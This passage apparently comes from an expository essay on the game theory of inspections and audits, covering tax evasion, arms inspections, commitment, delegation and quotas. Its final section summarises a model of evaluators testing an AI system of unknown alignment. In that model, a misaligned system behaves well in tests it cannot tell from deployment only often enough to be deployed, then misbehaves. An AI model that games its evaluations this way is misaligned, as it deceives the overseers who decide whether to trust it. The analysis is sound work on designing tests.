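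Game theorists have proposed tests, known as refinements, for whether such a belief is reasonable. Under one of them, D1, the inspector attributes an unexpected move to the type that would make it under the widest range of responses. Here that type is the plant with exactly 2.8 tonnes, since every other plant would need a lower audit rate to be tempted. But that plant would be hiding only 0.15 tonnes, so an audit would avert 7.5 and cost 10. The inspector would therefore not audit, plants would start to declare 2.65, and the grouping would break down. Andreoni and colleagues report that a related refinement, called divinity, eliminates all the equilibria in which taxpayers pool, though they add that such refinements remain controversial. They also report that with a fixed budget the separating equilibrium does not bring in the most revenue.

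### Honest plants as cover

A more obvious defect of the separating equilibrium is that nobody tells the truth. When the American tax authority intensively audited a random sample of returns for 1988, it found that 53% of households had paid the correct amount. Erard and Feinstein (1994), in *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, therefore added honest taxpayers. Graetz and colleagues had already done this in a model with two income levels, but their presence matters much more when income varies continuously.

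Suppose half the plants at every level of solvent are honest. A declaration of 2 tonnes may now be true, or it may come from a strategic plant that holds more. An audit finds something only half the time, so it is worth its cost only if the strategic plants behind that declaration hide 0.4 tonnes instead of 0.2. Strategic plants with more than 1.4 tonnes hide exactly 0.4. Those with less cannot hide that much without being detected, because an honest plant never declares less than 1. They all declare exactly 1 and hide 0.2 on average, which again leaves the inspector indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Declarations above 2.6 come only from honest plants, so the inspector does not audit them.

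Making half the plants honest reduces the average amount hidden per plant only from 0.2 to 0.18 tonnes, because the strategic plants use the honest ones as cover and hide nearly twice as much. The same offset appeared in the two-type game.

The example is easy to solve because every amount of solvent is equally common. In general, the amount a strategic plant hides depends on the ratio between honest plants that hold what it declares and strategic plants that hold what it really has. If small stocks are much more common than large ones, many honest plants make low declarations, so a strategic plant can hide more. Andreoni and colleagues note that this dependence makes the equation for the audit rate much harder to solve, but the model then makes the plausible prediction that evasion depends on how income is distributed.

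Honest plants also remove most of the other equilibria, without refinements. In the grouped equilibrium above, no plant declared 2.65 tonnes, but honest plants with 2.65 tonnes do declare it. If they were the only ones, the inspector would know the declaration was true and would not audit, so strategic plants would declare 2.65 too. Erard and Feinstein proved that pooling can survive only at the bottom of the range, as it does among the plants that declare exactly 1.

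The predictions then look much more like real auditing. The inspector does not know what an audit will find, and some audits catch a liar while others confirm a true report. If the authority announced its rule in advance, every audit would find an honest taxpayer, whereas real audits also catch liars. One such rule is the cut-off that *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares with random audits.

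Andreoni and colleagues, two of whom built the model with honest taxpayers, acknowledge that it still has problems. The authority is still exactly indifferent about auditing most returns, which seems unrealistic. Taxpayers in the model must work out how the audit rate varies with reported income, but in surveys most have little idea. Audits also take up honest people's time and worry them, so some might report more than they earned to avoid one. In the running example, a plant could do the same by declaring solvent it does not have.

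### When the inspector's costs are hidden

The inspector may also have a hidden type. If a plant does not know whether the local inspector is overworked, it does not know how burdensome an audit would be for that inspector, and so cannot be sure which declarations the inspector would consider worth auditing.

Reinganum and Wilde took this up in a 1988 note. Caballé and Panadés (2002), in *Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, summarise its finding that some uncertainty about the audit cost makes taxpayers more compliant and raises revenue, but that too much can make them less compliant. They criticise the note because its audit cost is a single number that taxpayers mistakenly think varies, and a tax authority could hardly rely on that mistake for long. Caballé and Panadés assume instead that auditors differ in skill and training, that taxpayers know the spread of costs, and that nobody knows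 which auditor will get a given return. They conclude that the effect of greater uncertainty could be positive or negative.

The two-type game shows why. With 200 strategic hazardous plants in 1,000, a known audit cost of 10 led to 125 false declarations. Now keep the average cost at 10 but let inspectors differ:

- If three quarters of inspectors have a cost of 6 and one quarter a cost of 22, false declarations fall to 68. The cheap inspectors can reach the deterrent audit rate of 0.6 by themselves, so bluffing stops at the level that makes them indifferent.
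- If half have a cost of 5 and half a cost of 15, all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluff. The cheap inspectors audit every declaration of "safe", but that gives an audit rate of only 0.5. The expensive ones stay out because an audit averts 14.3 on average.

The outcome depends on whether there are enough cheap inspectors to deter bluffing without the others. Similarly, in the model of Caballé and Panadés, reported income depends on the average of one divided by the cost, so very cheap auditors affect it more than very expensive ones.

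Tax agencies work hard to keep their selection methods secret, which leaves taxpayers unsure of the audit rate. Snow and Warren, in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, show that vagueness about the chance of an audit makes people who dislike ambiguity comply more and people who enjoy it comply less. Experiments find both kinds of people, and a tax authority cannot tell them apart, so Snow and Warren doubt that deliberate vagueness is a good policy.

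### Refusing inspection to look dangerous

In all these games the inspector decides whether to inspect. Suppose instead that plants can refuse, that inspections cost nothing, and that every plant wants the inspector to think it holds as little solvent as possible. If the inspector assumes that a plant which refuses holds the average of 2 tonnes, every plant with less than 2 will open its doors to prove it. The plants still refusing then hold 2.5 tonnes on average, so those with less than 2.5 also open their doors. This continues until only plants with 3 tonnes still refuse, since they gain nothing from an inspection. Economists call this unravelling, and it lets the inspector treat a refusal as an admission that the plant holds 3 tonnes.

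Unravelling requires that harmless parties want others to know they are harmless. A weak state with aggressive neighbours may want to hide that it is harmless. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may secretly acquire weapons of mass destruction and a big power that may attack it. The small power decides whether to try to arm and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who has nothing to gain from attacking even an unarmed state; a hawk, who would attack whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, who would attack a state known to be unarmed, would normally leave an armed one alone, and weighs the odds when unsure.

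Inspectors can count weapons but cannot read the ruler's mind. Most rulers want weapons only for defence. A few are of a type that Baliga and Sjöström call crazy: they value weapons in peacetime too, and might share them with terrorists. The following numbers satisfy the conditions of the model:

- Trying to arm costs the small state 23.5 and succeeds half the time.
- An attack costs the small state 110 if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed.
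- The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed state is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, and only the big power knows it. Its gain from attacking an armed state is 50 lower.
- An armed state left in peace costs the big power 10 if the ruler is normal and 60 if the ruler is crazy. One ruler in five is crazy.
- An inspection costs the small state 1.

In one equilibrium, a state admits inspectors only if it has weapons to show them, so a state that refuses must be unarmed. Everyone except the doves then attacks it, which means it is attacked half the time. A state that reveals weapons is attacked only by hawks, one time in five. Arming successfully therefore saves the state 55 − 2 − 1 = 52 on average. Half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth 26. This exceeds the cost of trying, so every ruler tries to arm.

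In another equilibrium every state refuses, so the big power learns nothing from a refusal. Crazy rulers always try to arm and normal rulers try one time in four, so a refusing state is armed with probability 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.2. A big power that would gain 3 from attacking an unarmed state is then indifferent, because it gets 3 − 0.2 × 50 = −7 if it attacks and −(0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 10) = −7 if it holds back. Big powers that would gain more than 3 attack, so the probability of an attack is 0.47. An attempt to arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.47 × 100 = 23.5 to a normal ruler, which equals its cost, so normal rulers are willing to randomise.

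| | Armed states admit inspectors | Every state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a state is armed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability that a refusing state is armed | 0 | 0.2 |
| Probability of attack if unarmed | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Probability of attack if armed | 0.2 | 0.47 |

An unarmed state refuses inspection because proof of weakness would raise the probability of attack from 0.47 to 0.5. An armed state refuses because the big power expects no state to reveal weapons, so it would take any ruler who did to be crazy and attack with probability 0.6. This belief is off the equilibrium path. If the big power continued to think that only one ruler in five was crazy, it would attack with probability 0.2, armed states would admit inspectors, and the big power could tell them from unarmed states. Baliga and Sjöström show that the off-path belief passes the D1 test, because a crazy ruler values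 keeping weapons in peacetime and so has the most to gain from anything that might prevent an attack.

Ambiguity leaves every type of big power better off in this example because fewer states arm. Even the opportunist with a gain of 3, who would most like to know whether the target is armed, loses 7 instead of 8.5. Normal rulers also lose slightly less, 51.7 instead of 52.5.

But this holds only for a narrow range of costs. If an attempt to arm cost more than 24.5, normal rulers would have no need to arm even if they could hide nothing, and the usual case for inspections would be right. Below 22.5, some opportunists would prefer inspections, and below 17.5, ambiguity would not reduce arming at all. At a cost of 20, there is another equilibrium in which the big power speaks first. Opportunists who want information demand inspections, and the small state responds by arming if it can and showing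 the result. Doves and hawks both send a friendly message, since neither needs the information and both prefer an unarmed opponent. This equilibrium fails if hawks are too common relative to doves, because the small state then has no reason to trust the friendly message.

Baliga and Sjöström offer Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and appears to have kept his enemies uncertain in both periods. This matches the equilibrium in which armed and unarmed states behave alike. They also cite a 2006 account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, which reports that Saddam told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. This is the unarmed state's motive in the model, although the evidence is second-hand and concerns only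 one man's reasoning.

The events before the 2003 invasion fit the model less well. Iraq readmitted United Nations inspectors in November 2002 and formally denied having the weapons, whereas an unarmed state in the model either refuses inspections or loses its protection as soon as the inspectors report. Real inspectors could not settle the question in a single visit, and doubt remained after they returned. The model also has only one big power, while Saddam had several enemies, and a bluff that deterred one of them could provoke another. Baliga and Sjöström leave the case of several big powers to future work. The invasion itself is consistent with the model, because the big power attacks unarmed states almost half the time even in the equilibrium where every state refuses inspections.

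## What the inspector gains by committing to an audit policy

An inspector who audits often enough to make every declaration true has no reason to go on auditing. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, describe this problem for a tax collector whose scheme makes everyone report honestly, so that the collector knows what each audit will reveal before paying for it. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, credits the point to Baron and Besanko, who studied audits of regulated firms in 1984. Because of this problem, some strategic plants keep bluffing in the game with hidden types. An inspector who could commit to auditing anyway would do much better.

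### What the promise is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 plants with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.4, 500 are safe, 300 are hazardous and honest, and 200 are hazardous and strategic. Suppose the inspector announces that it will audit just over 60% of "safe" declarations whatever it expects to find, and the plants believe it. A strategic hazardous plant now loses slightly more than 30 by bluffing, so all 200 tell the truth. The inspector audits about 300 of the 500 safe plants, finds no false declarations, and spends 3 per plant, compared with a loss of 6.25 per plant without commitment.

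Commitment leaves no plant worse off. A strategic hazardous plant loses 30 with or without commitment, and a safe plant faces almost the same chance of an audit. The inspector gains only because plants stop bluffing.

| Share strategic, *p* | Loss per plant without commitment | Loss per plant with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 (no audits) | 2.5 (no audits) |
| 0.12 | 3 (no audits) | 3 |
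| 0.20 | 5 (no audits) | 3 |
| 0.40 | 6.25 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 6.25 | 3 |

Commitment also makes audits worthwhile in populations where an uncommitted inspector would give up. At *p* = 0.2 an inspector who decides case by case audits nobody, because bluffers are too rare for a single audit to be worth its cost. But 300 audits at a total cost of 3,000 would deter all 100 bluffs, which would otherwise cause harm of 5,000. The uncommitted inspector counts only the violations an audit finds, while the committed inspector also counts those it prevents. Auditing therefore pays for a committed inspector when

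*p* > (1 − *q*)*c*β / (*qh*), with β = *s* / (*s* + *F*),

which is 0.12 in the example, compared with 0.25 for an uncommitted one.

The advantage of commitment can be larger when audits are imperfect. With a detection probability *d* of 0.65 and *p* = 0.4, the uncommitted inspector audits no one and loses 10 per plant. A committed inspector can deter every bluff by auditing 92% of "safe" declarations, which costs 4.6 per plant. At *d* = 0.5 commitment does not help, because even auditing every "safe" declaration would not deter a bluff.

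### Inspector leadership

The idea of committing to an audit policy is older than the economics of auditing. Maschler let the inspector, but not the inspected party, announce a mixed strategy in advance. He reasoned that the inspected party has already promised to comply, for instance by signing a treaty, and cannot openly threaten to break that promise. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) argues that it naturally suits inspection problems.

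Commitment changes the paradox about fines, because a higher fine now reduces the inspector's loss. In the two-by-two game without types, an inspector who announces an audit rate just over 0.6 loses 6 per firm instead of 10. If the fine rises from 20 to 70, a rate just over 0.3 is enough to deter violations and the loss falls to 3, whereas the uncommitted inspector still loses 10. The higher fine helps the committed inspector because the firm responds to the announced rate and the inspector does not reduce it further when compliance improves.

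von Stengel extended leadership to games in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over many periods. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment. The difference is that the inspected party mixes between legal and illegal behaviour if the inspector cannot commit, but acts legally under leadership for as long as any inspections remain.

An inspected party that is exactly indifferent could still choose to violate, which is why the rate in the example is "just over" 60%. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that once the inspector has announced its audit rates, the regulated parties settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the inspector. At exactly 60%, all 200 strategic hazardous plants might then bluff, and the loss would be 8.2 per plant. At 60.1% the loss is 3.005, and it keeps falling as the rate gets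 closer to 60%, so no rate is best. Their model has the same problem, so their algorithm finds a policy as close to the optimum as the inspector likes. They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help an inspector that commits to a policy.

False alarms make it harder for the inspector to keep its commitment. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who announce their procedures to the inspected party and whose tests sometimes raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party behaves legally. Every alarm is then false, and the inspector must keep investigating alarms despite knowing this.

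Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended leadership to games of incomplete information in 1991. A small change to the running example shows why hidden types matter even to a leader. Suppose 20 of the 200 strategic hazardous plants have an old building in which the safeguard costs 80 instead of 30, and the inspector cannot tell which ones. Deterring them requires an audit rate of 0.8, which costs 4,000 for all 1,000 plants. If the inspector stays just above 0.6, these 20 bluff and 12 of them are caught, but the total loss is only 3,520, so tolerating a few violations is cheaper. With 40 such plants, the loss at the lower rate would be 4,040, so it would be better to deter everyone.

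### Certain audits and cut-offs

Economists also came to study commitment through loans and insurance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why firms borrow by promising a fixed repayment when a share of the returns would spread risk better. In his model, the firm sees how its project turned out, but an investor can learn the result only through a costly audit. The two agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay.

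Without an audit, the payment must be a constant, because otherwise the firm would always claim the unverified result with the lowest payment. The firm must also have a reason to ask for an audit when the contract calls for one, so its payment after an audit, plus the cost of the audit, must be less than that constant. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract of this kind verifies only low results. It resembles ordinary debt, where the firm either repays a fixed sum or defaults and is investigated. In insurance, it resembles a deductible, since the insurer checks only losses large enough for a claim.

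The cut-off rule that Reinganum and Wilde derived in 1985 has the same form. A tax authority wants a lump sum from everyone who can afford it, and takes whatever the others have. It audits everyone who reports an income below the cut-off and nobody who reports one above it. People with incomes above the cut-off all pay the same amount, so they gain nothing by reporting a different income above it, and they are certain to be audited if they report one below it.

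A committed inspector in the running example could likewise audit every "safe" declaration. This would cost 5 per plant, less than the 6.25 without commitment but more than the 3 with random audits. A plant certain to be audited loses 50 by bluffing and 30 by telling the truth, so the threat is stronger than it needs to be. Townsend noticed that the same was true in his own model. With two possible results, the inspector can lower the probability of verification somewhat below one without tempting a firm with the high result to claim the low one, and the saved audit costs make one side better off without making the other worse off. He called this a major criticism of his scheme with fixed audits.

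### Why random audits beat certain ones

Border and Sobel studied the general case, with many levels of wealth and any audit probability. The collector, which may be a tax office or a gang, announces a tax and the chance of an audit for each reported level of wealth, and what it will take after an audit. It can never take more than a person has.

One of their examples has three levels of wealth and an audit cost of 1. The best scheme, if the collector never makes a net payment to anyone, is as follows:

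| Wealth | Share of people | Tax if not audited | Audit probability | Tax if audited and honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | – |

A person with 2 who reports it truthfully pays all of it but has a one in five chance of getting it all back, and so keeps 0.4 on average. If they claim to have 1, they are audited and lose everything with probability 0.6 and otherwise keep 1, which also averages 0.4. A person with 3 keeps 0.8 on average whichever level they report. The collector raises 1.1 per person after audit costs. If it had to audit each report either always or never, it could raise at most 1 per person, the same as it would get by taxing everyone 1 and auditing nobody.

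Border and Sobel prove that in an efficient scheme an honest person is never worse off for being audited, and usually gets a refund. If the tax collector raises the tax on unaudited reports and returns the money to people whose audits confirm their reports, honest people are no worse off on average. Liars pay the higher tax when they escape an audit and never receive the refund, so lying becomes less attractive and the collector can audit less. Border and Sobel also find that audits become less likely as reported wealth rises, and that nobody who reports the highest level is audited.

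The same device works on the plants. Suppose every plant that declares itself safe pays a deposit of 10, and a bluffer caught by an audit still loses 50 in all. At an audit rate of 0.5, a bluff costs 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 on average, the same as telling the truth. Safe plants lose nothing on average if those that pass an audit get their deposit back plus another 10. The deposit lowers the required audit rate from 0.6 to 0.5, and the cost from 3 per plant to 2.5.

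Taken to extremes, this scheme becomes absurd. With a deposit of 29, the inspector needs to audit only one in 21 "safe" declarations, but must return the deposit of each plant that passes and pay it a prize of 580. As the deposit approaches 30, the audit rate approaches zero and the prize grows without limit. Border and Sobel's example has the same problem, and they rule it out by forbidding net payments to the taxpayer, because nobody would believe the promise of a large enough prize. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) excludes a similar trick in which an employer pays a worker only in the rare event of an inspection.

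Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that when taxpayers are risk-averse, random audits with rewards for those audited and found honest are optimal in very general circumstances. With risk-averse taxpayers, an optimal scheme can also exist without an outside limit on rewards. This happens if the value of extra money falls fast enough as a person gets richer, because a tiny chance of an enormous reward is then a poor incentive.

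In an example by Ezra and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to choose the most productive of three actions. The employer's payoff is 0.50 without inspections, 0.55 when inspections are certain, and about 0.6 when they are random. Ezra and colleagues show that the advantage of random inspections over guaranteed ones can grow in proportion to the number of actions open to the worker. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) returns to Border and Sobel's model and identifies a smaller set of schemes that always contains an optimal one.

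Baron and Besanko had already added random, costly audits to a model of a regulated monopoly whose costs the regulator does not know. In *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024) study a government that buys from such a producer and may inspect its costs before production. The producer can walk away at any point, so the harshest punishment for a lie is to leave the producer with no profit. In the best scheme, the government inspects no cost report with certainty. It pays an uninspected producer just the cost it reported, and adds a bonus when an inspection confirms the report. Producers with low costs have the most to gain from exaggerating them, and the bonus gives these producers a reason to report truthfully. Unlike in the tax models, a higher reported cost does not always bring a higher chance of inspection.

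### What is lost when commitment fails

Under these schemes, the inspector must promise both to audit people it believes to be honest and to reward them afterward. Border and Sobel doubt that villagers would trust brigands to leave empty-handed after paying for a search. If the collector can be trusted only to take everything it finds, a scheme in which audits are certain rather than random becomes optimal, and the collector generally raises less. Honest people then lose as much from an audit as liars do, so a random audit no longer rewards honesty. In the plant example, an audited safe plant loses nothing even without a reward, so random audits still separate honest plants from liars, provided the inspector carries them out.

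Khalil (1997) asked how a buyer should write a contract with a producer whose costs are hidden if the buyer cannot promise to audit. Some lying then has to remain, as it does among the plants, because the buyer would stop auditing if every report were honest. The buyer substitutes for the promise by changing the contract. It orders more output from a producer who reports high costs than it would if it knew those costs. The extra output is wasteful, but a larger order means a larger payment, so the buyer gains more from uncovering a false report of high costs and is willing to audit even when lies are rarer.

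*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) separates a regulator's promise to inspect from its promise about what it will do after inspecting. The regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm, and only the firm knows the strictest limit under which it would stay in business. No money changes hands. With full commitment, the regulator inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a looser limit than they need. This reward depends on commitment because the regulator would like to withdraw it after seeing the firm's technology.

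A regulator that can commit only to limits can do as well as under the best scheme in which inspections are not random. It announces that a firm claiming to need a loose limit will face an impossibly strict one unless it is inspected. Without an inspection the firm would leave and the regulator would gain nothing, so the regulator inspects. If the regulator can commit only to inspections, its payoff is no higher than with limits alone and may be lower, because it must inspect some highly polluting firms that it would rather exclude without inspecting.

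A licensing rule could also take the place of a promise in the plant example. Suppose the law keeps any plant that claims to be safe closed until the inspector has visited, and the inspector loses more than 10 from each safe plant that stays closed. The inspector will then visit every plant that claims to be safe, even without having promised to, so no hazardous plant will make that claim. The loss is 5 per plant, compared with 3 under full commitment and 6.25 under none. It is higher than under full commitment because the inspector must audit every plant that claims to be safe, rather than only some of them.

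### Delegation

An inspector can also commit by handing the decision to somebody with different goals. Border and Sobel suggest that the brigands could set up a bureaucracy and pay its officials to follow the announced schedule. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, prove that delegation can work for income tax. A government that cannot commit to an audit policy gives control of audits to a manager, whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. This achieves the same welfare as full commitment. The government does not achieve that welfare if it keeps control of audits and commits directly to the same totals.

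In a simple version for the plants, the public loses 50 from an undetected bluff, but the agency values catching a bluffer at more than 50, perhaps because the treasury pays it a bounty. Fewer plants can then bluff in equilibrium, as when an inspector keeps the fines.

| Agency's value for a caught bluff | False declarations per 1,000 plants | Audits | Public loss per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 375 | 6.25 |
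| 100 | 56 | 333 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 306 | 3.3 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 300 | 3 |

The bounty is a transfer between two parts of the government, so it does not count as a loss here. The audit rate stays at 0.6, so the zealous agency does not audit everyone.

But a bounty can never remove the last few bluffs, because the agency earns it only by catching somebody. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority that pays an agent to monitor offenders, and finds that if several levels of monitoring lead to the same number of detected offences, the authority can induce the agent to choose only the lowest. Among the plants, an agency detects no bluffs if it audits nobody or if it audits often enough to deter them all, so pay based on the number of detections cannot reward the second policy without rewarding the first. The finding applies to many monitoring policies, especially intensive ones,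 even if the authority has unlimited funds for rewards.

### Reputation

An inspector who faces the same industry every year may keep its promise to audit in order to protect its reputation. Suppose the plants tell the truth as long as the inspector carries out its audits, but return permanently to the uncommitted equilibrium if it ever fails to. At *p* = 0.4, skipping the audits reduces the inspector's losses by 3,000 per 1,000 plants this year but increases them by 3,250 in every later year. The inspector does better by keeping its promise if it gives each year's losses at least 48% of the weight it gives the previous year's. At *p* = 0.15, breaking the promise adds only 750 to each later year's losses, and the necessary weight rises to 80%. Reputation therefore gives the inspector the least reason to keep its promise when few plants are strategic and an uncommitted inspector would not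 audit at all.

The plants must also be able to tell when the inspector has broken its promise. Pollrich points out that this is extremely difficult when the promised policy is random, since plants can't infer a broken promise from one missing audit. An inspector with 500 declarations to check can publish how many it audited, and a count of 50 would stand out if the policy implied about 300. An inspector responsible for a single plant can't publish a comparable count. Ahmadzadeh adds that political pressure may prevent a regulator from keeping promises that have become costly, and that a change in economic conditions can make it hard to tell a broken promise from a reasonable adjustment.

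Repetition can also discipline the regulated parties when fines are impossible. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner that repeatedly gives out a scarce resource, as a food bank does, without knowing how much each applicant usually needs it. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but cannot take the resource back, so it punishes false claims in later rounds. With a suitable rule, the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong applicant stops growing. The planner commits to its rule at the start, so the result shows how little auditing a committed planner may need, but it doesn't explain where the commitment comes from.

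### Quotas

A legislature can remove the inspector's choice by setting an audit rate or budget in law, much as some have begun to set audit duties for AI developers. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* treats a budget fixed in advance as a way to achieve a chosen audit rate.

A quota set as a share of "safe" declarations can rule out bluffing at lower cost than a fixed number of audits. A quota of 301 audits per 1,000 plants covers just over 60% of "safe" declarations if every plant tells the truth. But as with a limited budget, there is a second equilibrium in which all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluff and the audits cover too few declarations to deter them. To rule it out with a fixed number, the law must require more than 420 audits, which is 60% of the 700 "safe" declarations in that equilibrium. This costs 4.2 per plant if the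 inspector has to carry out all the audits every year. A quota of just over 60% of declarations costs 3, because the inspector needs the capacity for 420 audits but carries out only about 300 when plants tell the truth.

Das and colleagues find that audit rates that depend on what everyone has declared do no better than rates fixed in advance when audits have a constant cost, each party is too small to affect the totals, and a further technical condition holds. When capacity is fixed, an inspector can still choose whom to audit. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a good among several people, all of whom want as much as possible. The principal can audit only some of them. Everyone whose claim exceeds a cut-off enters a pool for random audits, and the principal also adjusts what people receive so that they have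 less reason to lie.

A quota fixes how many audits take place but not how thorough they are. Pollrich notes that an auditor's effort may be impossible to observe. An agency that must audit 60% of declarations and expects to find nothing has an incentive to make its visits short. If this lowers the detection probability from 1 to 0.8, deterrence requires an audit rate of 75%, and all the strategic hazardous plants can bluff even though the agency meets its quota.

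## Testing an AI system whose alignment is unknown

An evaluator cannot fine an AI system, as a regulator can fine a plant that lies about its solvent, because the system owns nothing. The only sanction left is to refuse to deploy it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* what tests can achieve under that limit. In their model, the inspector is an evaluator who must decide whether to release a system to perform some task, and the regulated party is the system. An aligned system prefers the action the evaluator wants, while a misaligned one prefers an action the evaluator does not want. The evaluator does not know which type it faces and gives misalignment a prior probability of π.

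If the system knows when it is being tested, the outcome is pooling, in which both types behave well in every test and the misaligned one pursues its own goals after deployment. Chen and colleagues therefore let the evaluator hide whether a task is real or a test. An evaluator can run identical copies of an AI system or reset its memory after each task, so the system, unlike a person taking exams, never knows how many tasks came before. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

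### Behaving well just often enough

The payoffs are as follows.

| | Evaluator | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is deployed and behaves well | *G* | *G* | −1 |
| System is deployed and misbehaves | −1 | −1 | *R* |
| System is not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*G* is the evaluator's benefit from good behaviour relative to the harm from bad behaviour. *R* is a misaligned system's gain from misbehaving relative to its loss from behaving well.

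Suppose the evaluator runs *N* tests and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. An aligned system always does. A misaligned system sees no difference between tasks, so it must behave well with the same probability γ in each test and in deployment. It passes all the tests with probability γ^*N*, and its expected payoff is

γ^*N* × [(1 − γ)*R* − γ] = γ^*N* × [*R* − (*R* + 1)γ].

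A higher γ makes deployment more likely but less rewarding. The two effects balance when *NR* = (*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)γ, which gives

γ = (*N* / (*N* + 1)) × (*R* / (*R* + 1)).

The second factor, *R*/(*R* + 1), is the system's break-even point. If the system behaved well more often than this, it would lose on average from being deployed. The first factor keeps γ below that point and rises towards 1 as the number of tests grows relative to the single real task.

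| Tests, with *R* = 1 | Behaves well in each task | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

Adding tests makes the system behave better in each one, but it also has to pass more of them. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first.

A misaligned system here strictly prefers to randomise, unlike the plants and inspectors in the audit games, who are indifferent. With one test and *R* = 1, it gets 1/8 on average if it behaves well a quarter of the time, −1 if it always behaves well, and 0 if it never does. It gains only when it behaves well in the test and then misbehaves in deployment. Because it cannot tell the two apart, it can do this only by chance.

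This calculation assumes that the system makes the plan γ in advance and keeps to it. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that a forgetful decision-maker may want to abandon its best plan partway through. Their example was an absent-minded driver who cannot remember which exits he has passed. Chen and colleagues assume that the system either keeps to the plan or reasons in one of the ways that lead to the same choice.

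### Screening, disciplining and commitment

The tests can help in two ways. They screen if they expose a misaligned system before deployment, and they discipline if they make it behave better afterwards. If the evaluator knew that a system was misaligned, it would break even on deploying it at a γ of 1/(*G* + 1). The system breaks even at *R*/(*R* + 1). When *RG* is 1 or less, no rate of good behaviour leaves both of them better off, so the evaluator can do no better than deploy every aligned system and no misaligned one. This perfect screening is worth (1 − π)*G*. When *RG* is above 1, the evaluator can profit even from misaligned systems, and the most it can get is

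(1 − π)*G* + π(*RG* − 1)/(*R* + 1).

In Proposition 1, Chen and colleagues show that an evaluator who can commit to a testing policy can get arbitrarily close to the better of these two outcomes by running enough tests. To screen, it deploys only systems that behave well in every test, whereas to discipline, it requires good behavior in only a fraction of them. Let π = 0.4, *R* = 1 and *G* = 3, and suppose the evaluator runs a long series of tests and sets the required fraction slightly below half. A misaligned system then behaves well just often enough to be deployed. It continues at the same rate after deployment because it does not know that the tests are over.

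According to Proposition 2, screening still works without commitment, because the evaluator already wants to refuse deployment after a failure and to deploy after a long perfect record. Disciplining works only in part. If misaligned systems behaved well half the time, deploying one would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 to the evaluator, so it would deploy even systems that had failed. Failing a test would then have no consequence, and misaligned systems would misbehave every time. In equilibrium they behave well only one time in four, which makes the evaluator indifferent between deploying and refusing them. By a corollary, the evaluator gets at most (1 − π)*G* in any equilibrium without commitment. With these numbers, a single test is enough to reach that limit.

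The evaluator may also try to keep a system unsure whether it is being tested, without altering its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose any number from 0 to 9 is equally likely. With *R* = 1, a misaligned system does best to misbehave at the first task, and it succeeds only if there are no tests, which has probability 1/10. Proposition 4 shows that with commitment, such random schemes also approach the best possible payoff, whether the evaluator wants to screen or to discipline.

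Proposition 5 shows that tests achieve nothing without commitment. The longest possible series of tests ends in a task that the system knows is real, and a misaligned system misbehaves there. Its good behaviour during the tests gives the evaluator no reason to trust it more. An evaluator who was unwilling to deploy the system untested is therefore still unwilling, and one who was willing would have done just as well without the tests.

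| Evaluator's expected payoff, with π = 0.4 and *R* = 1 | *G* = 0.5 | *G* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 (deploys nothing) | 1.4 (deploys everything) |
| System remembers, no commitment | 0 | 1.4 |
| System forgets, no commitment | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Commitment, with or without memory | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Every row except the first gives the best result for a large number of tests. In the last row, the evaluator's promise is harder to keep if the system remembers, because the evaluator must then sometimes deploy it untested, which loses 0.1 on average at *G* = 0.5. If the system forgets, the evaluator only has to turn away some systems that would have been worth deploying.

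### What compliance is worth to the system

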